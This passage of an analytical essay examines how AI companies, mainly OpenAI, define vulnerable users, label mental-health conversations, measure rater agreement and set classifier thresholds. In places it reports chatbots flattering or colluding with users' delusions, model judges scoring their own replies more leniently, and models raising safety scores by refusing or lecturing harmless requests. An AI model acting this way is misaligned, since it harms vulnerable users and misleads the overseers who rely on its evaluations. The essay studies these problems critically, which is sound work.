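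Violence against others raises the opposite worry, that the threshold is too high. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact them. It later wrote to Canada's AI minister that this was because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". In early 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the standard OpenAI applied as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

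The formula above gives critics of this decision a strong argument, because eight deaths are so much worse than a mistaken visit that even a small chance of preventing them could justify a call. But a low threshold applies to everyone who writes something similar, and most of them will never hurt anyone. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) favours a law requiring companies to report serious threats, and proposes that experts screen the cases first. It concedes that such a law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether there was a credible threat of imminent harm.

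"Imminent" may be the wrong word to rely on so heavily. It helps decide whether officers should go to a house tonight, but it is a poor test of whether anyone should look at the case again, since an attack can be a serious prospect even when it is months away. A company could keep a high bar for urgent referrals and a lower one for further investigation.

OpenAI has since moved somewhat in this direction. Its April 2026 wording drops "serious physical" from the description of harm. Under the policy, the criteria are also flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that show a fixation on violence, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports. Some people who write about killing others are also suicidal, and for them an abrupt ending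 carries the risk that Saltz and Leibowicz describe.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the new wording led to more referrals. The company also didn't say how many of the people referred turned out to be dangerous, which would show whether the threshold is in the right place. OpenAI plans to publish its first community safety report in early 2027.

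## Defining a vulnerable user

A rule about crises applies only once a user is in serious trouble. Companies and lawmakers also want to protect people whom a chatbot could easily harm but hasn't harmed yet, and they usually call these people "vulnerable". Vulnerability is harder to define than a crisis because it concerns what might happen to a person as well as their current state.

### Groups, situations and products

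The easiest definition to apply is a list of groups, such as children, people with a disability or people with a psychiatric diagnosis. The bioethicist Florencia Luna objects that a list treats vulnerability as a label and hides large differences within each group. In one of her examples, which *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells, a woman becomes vulnerable if her country restricts her reproductive rights, not simply by being a woman, and she becomes more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate.

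Luna prefers to think of vulnerability in layers. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes a layer as a disposition that raises someone's risk of harm in a particular context. A layer can be internal, such as an illness, or external, such as a discriminatory policy. People can have several layers at once and gain or lose them one at a time. A "trigger" turns a layer into actual harm, and layers with "cascading effects" make other layers worse.

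A list of psychotic disorders would not have covered the San Francisco patient who hoped to reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Adding everyone on an antidepressant would have covered her, along with tens of millions of other people. In Luna's terms, the patient's layers of vulnerability were grief, sleep loss and a prescribed stimulant, and the chatbot's encouragement may have been the trigger. Sleep loss was the layer most likely to cascade and the easiest to remove.

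Vulnerability can also depend on the product. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) distinguishes intrinsic and situational vulnerabilities from relational ones, which arise when one party has an advantage over the other. A companion app that stores users' confessions and earns more when they return has this advantage over all of them, including those with no diagnosis or recent loss. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing large online platforms, similarly defines vulnerability as a heightened risk to a person's rights arising from unequal dependencies, rather than as an inherent deficit.

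This could make everyone vulnerable. *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* warns that the word becomes too vague to mean anything if used too broadly. Such a broad definition would be useless for deciding which users of a companion app need extra care. But it identifies a problem with the app, which the company can fix for all users without finding out which of them are dependent on it.

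Worse, lists of vulnerable groups can hurt the people on them. *Shared decision making in mental health* argues that labelling people with mental illness as vulnerable can stigmatise them and lead researchers to exclude them from studies, which leaves doctors knowing less about how to help them. *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* explains that Catriona Mackenzie and colleagues call a vulnerability "pathogenic" when it arises from the help a person receives. If a man with well-controlled bipolar disorder asks a chatbot to review his business plan and gets a warning about grandiosity, he will probably stop mentioning his diagnosis, and the chatbot won't know about it when it matters.

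### Who counts as vulnerable in EU law

EU consumer law starts from an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive makes an exception for practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Courts assess these practices from the perspective of the average member of that group. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out that the vulnerability must also be foreseeable.

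This definition covers many people with a mental illness, and "credulity" could cover some without one. But people who haven't slept for several days are not a clearly identifiable group in any ordinary sense. *The Perfect Match?* (2025), an article first published in 2017, examines when profiling turns an average consumer into a vulnerable one, and suggests that the law may need to recognise new vulnerable groups online. The question is more pressing for chatbots, because people tell them things that an advertiser in 2017 would have had to guess.

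The AI Act has a narrower list. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's first proposal treated vulnerability as a label, according to *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, and the European Parliament suggested adding layers such as socio-economic factors. The final text kept the list and added social or economic situation to it.

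The Act's recitals take their definition of "disability" from the European Accessibility Act, which requires a long-term impairment. Many people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should qualify. Someone whose delusions clear up in two weeks probably doesn't, and neither does someone with mild early symptoms and no diagnosis. Grief, loneliness and sleep loss don't obviously fit any of the three headings. These are not marginal cases, since most of Vanderbilt's patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, when it is often unclear whether an impairment will last.

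The Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. According to the law firm Wiggin, one of their examples is a chatbot that ostensibly offers mental health support but exploits its users' vulnerability.

For people outside the list, the guidance on Article 5(1)(a) matters more. That provision bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whoever the victim is. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, authorities should normally consider an average member of the affected group, but they may consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised, as a long chatbot conversation nearly always is. Examples include a wellbeing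 chatbot that exploits users' individual vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise without rest or water, and a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend the harm. Children, old people and people with disabilities also get extra protection, because harm that is minor for most people may count as significant for them.

It is less clear whether Article 5(1)(a) covers sycophancy. A chatbot that praises a delusion because its training made it agreeable is not obviously using a "purposefully manipulative" technique. The Commission also says that incidental false statements may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users and added suitable safeguards. Yet the provider in the wellbeing example also meant no harm, and it still breaks the law because it took no precautions. A disputable reading of the rule on manipulation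 may therefore protect an undiagnosed, sleepless user, but the rule about vulnerable people does not.

### Psychiatry's attempt to identify people at risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Australia began to define a "high-risk mental state", hoping to treat people before they became psychotic. Psychiatrists now call it clinical high risk for psychosis. Most people who qualify have attenuated symptoms, which are weaker or less frequent than those of full psychosis. A man might suspect that his neighbours are watching him but still be able to doubt it. Others qualify because they had a brief psychotic episode that ended by itself, or because they have a genetic risk of schizophrenia and are functioning much worse than before.

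The DSM-5 work group first proposed a "psychosis risk syndrome", then renamed it attenuated psychosis syndrome. Zachar, First and Kendler (2020) recount in *The DSM-5 proposal for attenuated psychosis syndrome* that the rationale changed with the name, as the emphasis moved from the risk of a future illness to the help that people with these symptoms already needed.

The proposal divided people who all wanted to help the same patients. *Values and DSM-5* (Gonçalves, Dantas and Banzato, 2016) reports that the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy organisation, supported it because a diagnosis could bring earlier care, but wanted a very high threshold for prescribing antipsychotics. Allen Frances, who had chaired the work on DSM-IV, considered it the worst proposal in DSM-5. He expected doctors to give these drugs, which can cause weight gain and heart problems, to young people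 who would never become psychotic. The work group was also split, and one member, Jim van Os, argued in a published debate with another, Carpenter, that population-wide measures would do more good than diagnosing risk in individuals.

Zachar and colleagues report that everyone agreed to list the syndrome as a condition for further study because the field trials had included too few cases to establish reliability. This meant nobody had to settle the dispute. *Attenuated psychosis syndrome in DSM-5* adds that clinicians outside research centres had applied the criteria less reliably, and that the boundary with schizotypal personality disorder was unclear. The syndrome remained a condition for further study in DSM-5-TR.

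Salazar De Pablo, Radua and colleagues (2023), in *Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk*, pooled 130 studies of people who met the high-risk criteria and found that 15% developed psychosis within one year, 19% within two and 25% within three. In an earlier analysis of 27 studies, cited in *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis*, the three-year figure was 36%. The share depends on who comes to the clinic as well as on the criteria, so a company can't assume that the same share of its users who meet the criteria would develop psychosis.

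A fairer test compares people who meet the criteria with others who sought help at the same clinics but did not meet them. Raballo, Preti and Poletti (2026), in *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers*, combined 14 such studies:

| | Developed psychosis | Did not, or left the study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the high-risk criteria | 422 | 1,798 | 2,220 |
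| Did not meet them | 26 | 2,231 | 2,257 |

After adjusting for differences between the studies, an estimated 14.7% of people who met the criteria developed psychosis, compared with 1.6% of those who did not meet them. In the raw counts, the criteria identified 422 of the 448 people who developed psychosis (94%). They also identified 1,798 people who did not develop it during the study, about four for every one who did. Some of those 1,798 may have become ill after leaving the study.

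Two London studies that started from first-episode patients, however, found that a service for people at risk of psychosis had detected few of them beforehand. *Only a small proportion of patients with first episode psychosis* (Ajnakina, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 338 first-episode patients in two boroughs with one of the world's most established services of this kind. The service had seen 14 of them (4.1%) before they became psychotic. Another 41 (12.1%) were already psychotic when they first came to it, and the remaining 283 had never come. *Can We Detect the Undetected?* (Inns, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, found that the service had detected 119 of 1,545 patients (7.7%). That study left out patients with no records from more than six months before their illness began, so the figure does not describe all first-episode patients.

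Most of the people this approach identifies don't develop psychosis within three years, and it misses more than nine in ten of the people who do develop it. Tightening the criteria would wrongly flag fewer people but miss even more of those who become psychotic.

However, the two problems have different causes. Inns and colleagues found that about 85% of both detected and undetected patients had shown at least one psychotic symptom beforehand, for an average of about 18 months. The criteria might well have fitted many of the undetected patients if anyone had assessed them. Few of them reached the service, although its staff had given talks in schools, churches, barbers' shops and betting shops.

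A chatbot might reach more people than a clinic, because it talks to people who would never visit one. But it would also talk to far more people who are well. Inns and colleagues report about 42 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year in England. Suppose a detector flagged 5% of the public, including all 42 of those people. It would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would become psychotic that year.

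The high-risk criteria for psychosis would be a terrible basis for telling users that they are at risk, though they might be an acceptable basis for asking how users are sleeping. Many people who meet the criteria and never become psychotic still have depression, anxiety or trouble at work, so they need help even though the prediction was wrong. The DSM-5 work group was right to move from future risk to current need, and a company defining vulnerability should do the same.

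### The same reply, judged with and without the user's circumstances

Knowing something about the user can change whether a reply counts as safe. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary questions about health and money, of the kind people post on Reddit. Professionals in each field wrote profiles of imaginary people with low, medium and high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant having several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile.

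When rated without a user profile, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". The same replies scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people. They scored 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability, so the generic rating was slightly too strict for that group. An average score can therefore look reassuring while the people most at risk get bad advice.

The researchers then tested whether users could solve this by describing themselves. They added one, three or five facts about the person to each question and collected new replies. With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the ratings with and without a full profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to share. The two lists were nearly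 the same, so the remaining gap is hard to attribute to users mentioning the wrong facts.

Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts, a serious weakness that Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge. A model that is told a user is poor, sick and isolated may rate every reply lower, whether or not the advice is worse for that person. The study also covered single questions about health and money, not long conversations with people losing touch with reality. It is good evidence that a safety test should include users' circumstances, but weak evidence of how much those circumstances affect the safety of a reply.

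### How a company can find out

The simplest way to learn that a user is vulnerable is for the user to say so. Disclosure is usually accurate, and the user decides what to reveal. It works best for people who know they have a condition and trust the chatbot enough to mention it. Most people at the start of a first psychotic episode are not in that group, because they have no diagnosis to disclose and many don't think they are ill.

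Age is easier to infer than mental health. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT, using signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can verify their age, for example with a selfie. Unlike vulnerability, age has a correct answer that a document can confirm, so a company can measure how often its predictions are wrong. But age is a crude guide to psychosis. The patients in the study by Inns and colleagues were nearly 29 on average when they became ill, so rules for under-18s would have covered few of them.

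Inference from conversations could reach people whom the other two methods miss. There is some evidence that programs can find symptoms in text. Inns and colleagues used software to extract 65 symptoms and types of substance use from medical records, and for each one, at least 80% of the instances it found were correct. But clinicians had already recognised the symptoms when they wrote those records. A chatbot would have to detect them in the words of someone who may be joking, praying or writing a novel.

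The loss of privacy is also greatest here, because the company creates health information that the user never chose to give. EU data protection law generally forbids processing health data without explicit consent or another specific justification, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules for sensitive data also cover sensitive facts that other data reveal indirectly. A company that can tell which users are lonely could use that knowledge to protect them or to sell them a companion subscription. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (2023) warns about this kind of targeted advertising and notes that outside researchers usually lack the access needed to detect it.

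Errors may also fall unevenly across groups. A classifier that learned about delusions mostly from secular English speakers could flag ordinary religious talk from other users. Relying on disclosure or voluntary services can also miss some groups more than others. Among patients with a known birthplace in Ajnakina and colleagues' study, 10 of the 12 whom the service had seen while at risk were born in the UK, compared with 124 of the 265 who had never come to it. Twelve patients are too few to show much, but the difference is a reason to check which groups a method misses as well as which it wrongly flags.

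Inferring that a user may be vulnerable is beneficial enough to justify doing it in some cases, provided the company limits what it does with the result. If a user seems not to have slept for days, the chatbot can respond to that in the conversation without adding "possible psychosis" to their account. A lasting record should normally come from the user, who should be able to delete it. Protections that inconvenience other users almost not at all, such as not praising a broken proof, should apply to everyone, much as van Os recommended for psychosis. Luna's layers of vulnerability come and go, so a man who told a chatbot about a terrible month should not still get special treatment a year later unless he wants it.

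## Writing labels and checking whether clinicians agree on them

A definition of "crisis" or "vulnerable user" has no effect until somebody applies it to conversations. If the definition is vague, two raters who both accepted it often find at this stage that they apply it differently.

In October 2025, OpenAI described its process for this work in five steps. It maps the possible harms, begins to measure them, asks outside experts to review its definitions and policies, retrains the model and changes the product, and then keeps measuring. It uses its taxonomies to label both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and the two kinds of label are easy to confuse when the results appear as percentages. Because measurement starts before the outside review, the company has to redo its early counts if the experts change a definition.

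### Message, conversation or user

A rater can label a single message, a whole conversation or a user over time. Labeling single messages is quick and shows where a conversation went wrong. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one model play vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, while other models scored the chatbots' replies. The average score of the individual exchanges closely tracked the score for the whole conversation (a correlation of 0.87), but only the exchange scores could be used to locate the first seriously concerning reply. When the researchers rewrote that reply, the chatbot's later replies were also less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

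A single message is a poor unit for labelling anything that builds up over time. "I barely slept" is an ordinary complaint the first time, but a possible sign of mania if the user keeps saying it for days. OpenAI's tests have moved towards larger units for this reason. Its standard tests grade only the last reply in a fixed conversation. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) added simulated conversations that change in response to the model, and it counts every reply. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also ran these tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This comes close to labelling a user over time, which is the right unit for mania but also the most intrusive one.

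The unit affects what a score means. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on simulated conversations about self-harm, so about 90% of its replies complied with policy. Suppose each conversation had ten replies. If the violations fell at random, only about 35% of conversations would be free of them (0.901^10), but if they were all in the same few conversations, about 90% would be. The score doesn't show which is the case, though a parent would want to know.

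### Criteria, overlapping labels and "uncertain"

Inclusion criteria define what counts, and exclusion criteria rule out things that only look similar. OpenAI's taxonomy for emotional reliance combines the two by requiring signs of exclusive attachment to the model "at the expense of" relationships, well-being or obligations. A man who chats with the model every night but still sees his friends doesn't fit. But the rater has to find evidence of harm in the transcript, and people rarely mention the friends they have stopped calling.

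Some exclusions leave gaps. OpenAI began its mental health taxonomy with psychosis and mania rather than depression because its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. A severely depressed user who is neither suicidal nor psychotic may therefore fit neither guide. Labels can also depend on the user's age. OpenAI's policies on emotional reliance and eating disorders are stricter for users under 18, so a rater who doesn't know the user's age can't label a reply that would be acceptable for an adult but a violation for a teenager.

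Raters should normally be able to apply several labels at once, since a manic user may also be suicidal. OpenAI acknowledges that its categories overlap. If raters had to choose one label, two who noticed both problems could choose differently and be counted as disagreeing, much as clinicians did with patients who had several disorders in the DSM-5 field trials. When the software later has to pick one response, a fixed order of priority can determine which label it uses. Merging labels too early hides information. For example, OpenAI's mental health test gives one score for isolated delusions, psychosis and mania together, so a high score could hide poor handling of mania.

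An "uncertain" option is worth including because transcripts leave out so much. Without it, raters guess, and nobody can tell those guesses from informed labels in the data. Raters may also use the option to avoid hard decisions, though, and labels on hard cases are the most useful for developing a rule. A reasonable compromise is to require raters to say why they are unsure. A rater might write "I would need to know whether he has slept", which is something the chatbot could ask. If the reason is "This is right on the boundary", someone should improve the definition.

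### Labels that stand in for a diagnosis

Long before chatbots, researchers who wanted to detect mental illness on social media had millions of posts but few diagnoses, so they based their labels on proxies, such as a user's own statement that they had schizophrenia. In 2019 Sindhu Ernala and colleagues trained classifiers on several such proxies and tested them on posts from actual patients. The classifiers had done well on new data of the kind they were trained on, but they did badly on the patients' posts. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) reports that an analysis of the errors pointed to weak theory, biased samples and doubts about what the proxies measured.

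Newer studies have similar problems. *The Topology of Recovery* (2026) counted forum users as improved if phrases like "therapy is helping" appeared in the last fifth of their posts but not the first fifth. Reliability on a sample of posts was excellent, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89. But the label agreed only moderately with behavioural signs of recovery, such as posting less often (0.41), and with the majority judgement of human annotators (0.52). People can easily agree on whether a phrase is present, but their agreement is little evidence of whether the person has recovered.

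*Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.222 for agreement between a language model's mental health labels and human ones. It recommends separating personal disclosure from general discussion, advocacy and stories about other people, which use much the same words. A chatbot taxonomy needs the same distinctions, because a user who asks about her brother's delusions is not thereby reporting her own. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) found a similar gap in 17 influential papers that measure social concepts from text. The papers more often showed that a measure was well defined and stable than that it isolated the intended concept.

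OpenAI's "possible signs" of psychosis or mania are a proxy too. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) suggests checking proxies against clinical data, even if only for some participants. An AI company could work with a hospital to collect chat logs from consenting patients and compare its labels with their doctors' assessments. This would be slow and the sample would be small, but even complete agreement among people reading transcripts can't replace it.

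### What 71–77% agreement means

OpenAI draws its clinical advice from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed to the October 2025 work by writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating their safety or giving general advice. Each did one or more of these tasks, but not all of them rated responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, apparently 677 about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 630 about suicide and self-harm, and 507 about emotional reliance. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, depending on the category.

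The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability but gives no kappa, and kappa depends on how often the clinicians called a reply undesirable. The calculation below assumes that both raters did so equally often:

| Assumed share of replies rated undesirable | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
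|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 35% | 54.5% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

These shares are assumptions, because OpenAI did not publish the real ones. If the share was 50%, the clinicians agreed about as well as the DSM-5 trial clinicians did on schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder. If it was 20%, they agreed no better than the trial clinicians did on depression, and perhaps much worse. The higher shares seem more likely, because bad replies were presumably common: OpenAI chose difficult conversations and included replies from an older model. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often both raters, one rater or neither objected.

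More importantly, the 71–77% measures agreement about replies, not about whether users are ill. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. Nearly any psychiatrist would recognise a possible psychotic symptom. The model reply tells the user flatly that no aircraft or outside force can do this, then offers breathing exercises and suggests talking to a doctor or friend. Psychiatrists who agreed about the symptom could still disagree about whether to contradict the belief so directly. The 71–77% therefore does not support OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, and the announcement includes no agreement figure for those labels.

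### When experts disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines disagreement about replies more closely. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between replies. Agreement ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

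The researchers emphasise that experts disagreed most on the most dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' ratings deviated from their average by 0.60 points on replies about suicidal thoughts and about hallucinations, compared with 0.46 on replies about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points, and the low agreement across all subjects is the bigger problem.

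Some of the disagreement arose because the psychiatrists applied different standards for boundaries. One gave 92% of replies a 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, so further discussion would produce a false consensus. The interviews support this for boundaries. The evidence is weaker for the strict psychiatrist's overall outlook, because the paper contradicts itself about the scales for harm. It first describes 5 as the best score on every scale, then treats this psychiatrist's high scores for harm as meaning more harm. If the first description is right, the psychiatrist thought the replies were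 inadequate but safe. The study also can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was, because nobody rated the same reply twice.

By the standard formula, averaging scores from about nine psychiatrists like these would raise the overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.75, which counts as excellent. Boundaries would need about 32 psychiatrists to reach the same level. But however precise, the average would still combine two different rules. If one expert rates a reply 2 and another rates it 4, the average of 3 may not match anyone's view of good care.

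A better remedy is to separate the factual question from the policy decision. Any two raters can check whether a reply says that it comes from an AI. The company should decide openly, after hearing both psychiatrists, whether every reply about mental health should say so. Raters can then apply the rule even if they dislike it. No checklist can specify how warmly to answer a suicidal person, so on questions like that the company should keep every rater's score instead of replacing the scores with a majority vote. Jafari and colleagues sensibly suggest recording each rater's clinical approach and treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review.

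Narrower questions seem to help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five specific points, including whether the chatbot had noticed a possible risk. But the most common disagreement (27.5% of the 229 disagreements) was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", and a rating halfway between them would have matched neither rater's judgment.

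The choice of raters matters as much as their number. Psychiatrists are the obvious choice for recognising symptoms. People who have been psychotic may be better judges of whether a reply would have made them close the app, and a member of someone's church can say whether a belief is unusual there. A panel of three American-trained psychiatrists, like the one Jafari and colleagues used, can't provide all of this knowledge.

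### Models as judges and the meaning of "clinically validated"

Clinicians can't read every test conversation, so companies use language models to grade replies. In the suicide study, agreement between the clinicians and various model judges ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, which is high. A model can therefore apply a specific rubric much as clinicians do, but the rubric itself could still be wrong.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their audit "clinically validated", a phrase that refers to several checks of very different strength. In the largest, 27 verified doctors gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. Seventeen of the doctors did not state a specialty. Of the ten who did, six were general practitioners, three were non-specialists, one was an anaesthetist and none was a psychiatrist. The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model judge's and at only 0.41 with each other's.

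Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. That is fair, but it is a low standard because the doctors agreed weakly with each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.31. The judge may still match the average opinion of many doctors quite well. If two doctors correlate at only 0.41 because each makes independent errors, even a perfect judge would correlate with one doctor at about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. The judge's correlation of 0.49 is about 77% of that maximum. This calculation covers only which replies are worse, not how bad they are.

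The other checks are easier to pass. A psychiatrist's scores for whole conversations agreed well with the judge's (0.73), but he was one of the study's lead researchers and had helped write the simulated users and choose the risks to score. The judge also distinguished high-risk from low-risk replies almost perfectly, but the researchers had instructed a model to write extreme examples of each. Scores from two judge models made by different companies correlated at 0.91, but shared mistakes could contribute to that agreement. Models scored their own replies more leniently than other judges did.

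"Clinically validated" therefore means that doctors helped design the audit and that its scores resemble doctors' opinions. None of the checks involved patients or their outcomes. The audit is still useful for comparing chatbots, which is its stated purpose, but a regulator who thought the phrase meant what it means for a blood test would be badly misled.

### OpenAI's "not_unsafe" scores

OpenAI's main published measure, "not_unsafe", also relies on model graders. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines it as a check that the model produced no output disallowed by the relevant OpenAI policy. The October update raised the score from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance. A cold or useless reply can pass if it breaks no rule, and the grader checks replies against OpenAI's policy, not a clinical standard.

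The tests may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score low. Even an unchanged model may do better when retested on the cases it handled worst, as GPT-4o did in DelusionEval.

Scores for the same model changed between reports. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in October and 0.688 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days later. GPT-5.3 Instant's score for self-harm in simulated conversations was 0.911 in March 2026, 0.924 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May, and 0.816 in August. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test data change, and it scores the latest version of each older model, so only scores within the same report can be safely compared.

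One worrying comparison is in the August report, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 for self-harm, significantly worse than the 0.967 of the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. This is weak reassurance because such replies are rare and, as OpenAI explained in November 2025, small online trials have wide error bars.

The September report renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and extended it to cover the model's actions. It also reports how often the model refuses or lectures users who have made harmless requests. Reporting this is an improvement because a model could otherwise get a high "not_unsafe" score by refusing.

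### Diagnostic and descriptive names

A team that has settled its criteria still has to name the label, and the name influences how people use it.

| Diagnostic name | Descriptive name | What the diagnostic name adds without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | States that an outside force controls their thoughts | That the user believes it, and that no story or joke explains it |
| Mania | Reports three nights of little sleep and sudden grand plans | That the change is unusual for them and amounts to an episode |
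| Suicidal patient | States a wish to die | That the user is in treatment, and that the wish is current |
| AI psychosis | Says that the chatbot has revealed a mission to them | That the chatbot caused or worsened an illness |

Diagnostic names are short, clinicians know how to act on them, and they connect a company's data to decades of research. But they can lead raters to assume details that the transcript omits, and lead others to mistake a count of messages for a count of patients. In a data leak, a diagnostic label attached to an account would also do far more damage than a note that the user had three bad nights.

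Descriptive names can be long, and a list of hundreds would be unusable. They also still require clinical judgement, because someone has to decide which statements are worth recording. As a compromise, Jafari and colleagues sorted their test cases by symptoms and associated risks instead of diagnosis, with labels such as "colludes with delusions". That label describes what the chatbot did, but the rater still needs to know what a delusion is.

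Most chatbot rules work best when raters apply the descriptive label and a separate note uses the clinical term to explain why the label matters. If psychiatrists later redefine mania, the company can rewrite the note and keep the labelled conversations. Whether descriptive names also improve agreement is an open question, but it would be easy to test by giving two groups of raters the same transcripts and criteria, changing only the names, and comparing the kappas.

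## Setting thresholds and reading prevalence figures

A company with a trained classifier has to choose the score at which it acts. It may also count the users above a certain score and publish the total as a prevalence figure. Both are difficult because very few chatbot users are psychotic in any given week.

### False alarms among a million users

Suppose that 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, are psychotic or manic. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 630 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 9,993 people, so only about 6% of the people it flags are psychotic or manic.

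*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, in which π is the true prevalence:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

When π is tiny, nearly everything depends on the specificity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
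| 90% | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 100% | 99% | 700 | 9,993 | 7% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

A specificity of 99.9% is hard to demonstrate. If engineers test the classifier on 1,000 users who are well and it flags none of them, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 0.3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, only 17% of the flags among the million users would be correct.

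Sensitivity is even harder to check, because the missed cases are among users nobody has reviewed. A classifier that caught half of the 700 cases would leave 350 among roughly 990,000 unflagged users. If reviewers read the conversations of 10,000 of those users, picked at random, they would expect to find three or four cases.

Checking the conversations that a screen rejected works much better when the subject is common. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) extracts the mental health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health. Experts found that a first screen had missed about 6%, mostly in a few types, such as conversations about substance use or in languages other than English. A developer who knows where the misses are can fix them by screening those types again.

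Outsiders can test sensitivity by posing as users in trouble. The nonprofit Common Sense Media did this with OpenAI's alerts to parents. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. OpenAI replied that linking the accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert.

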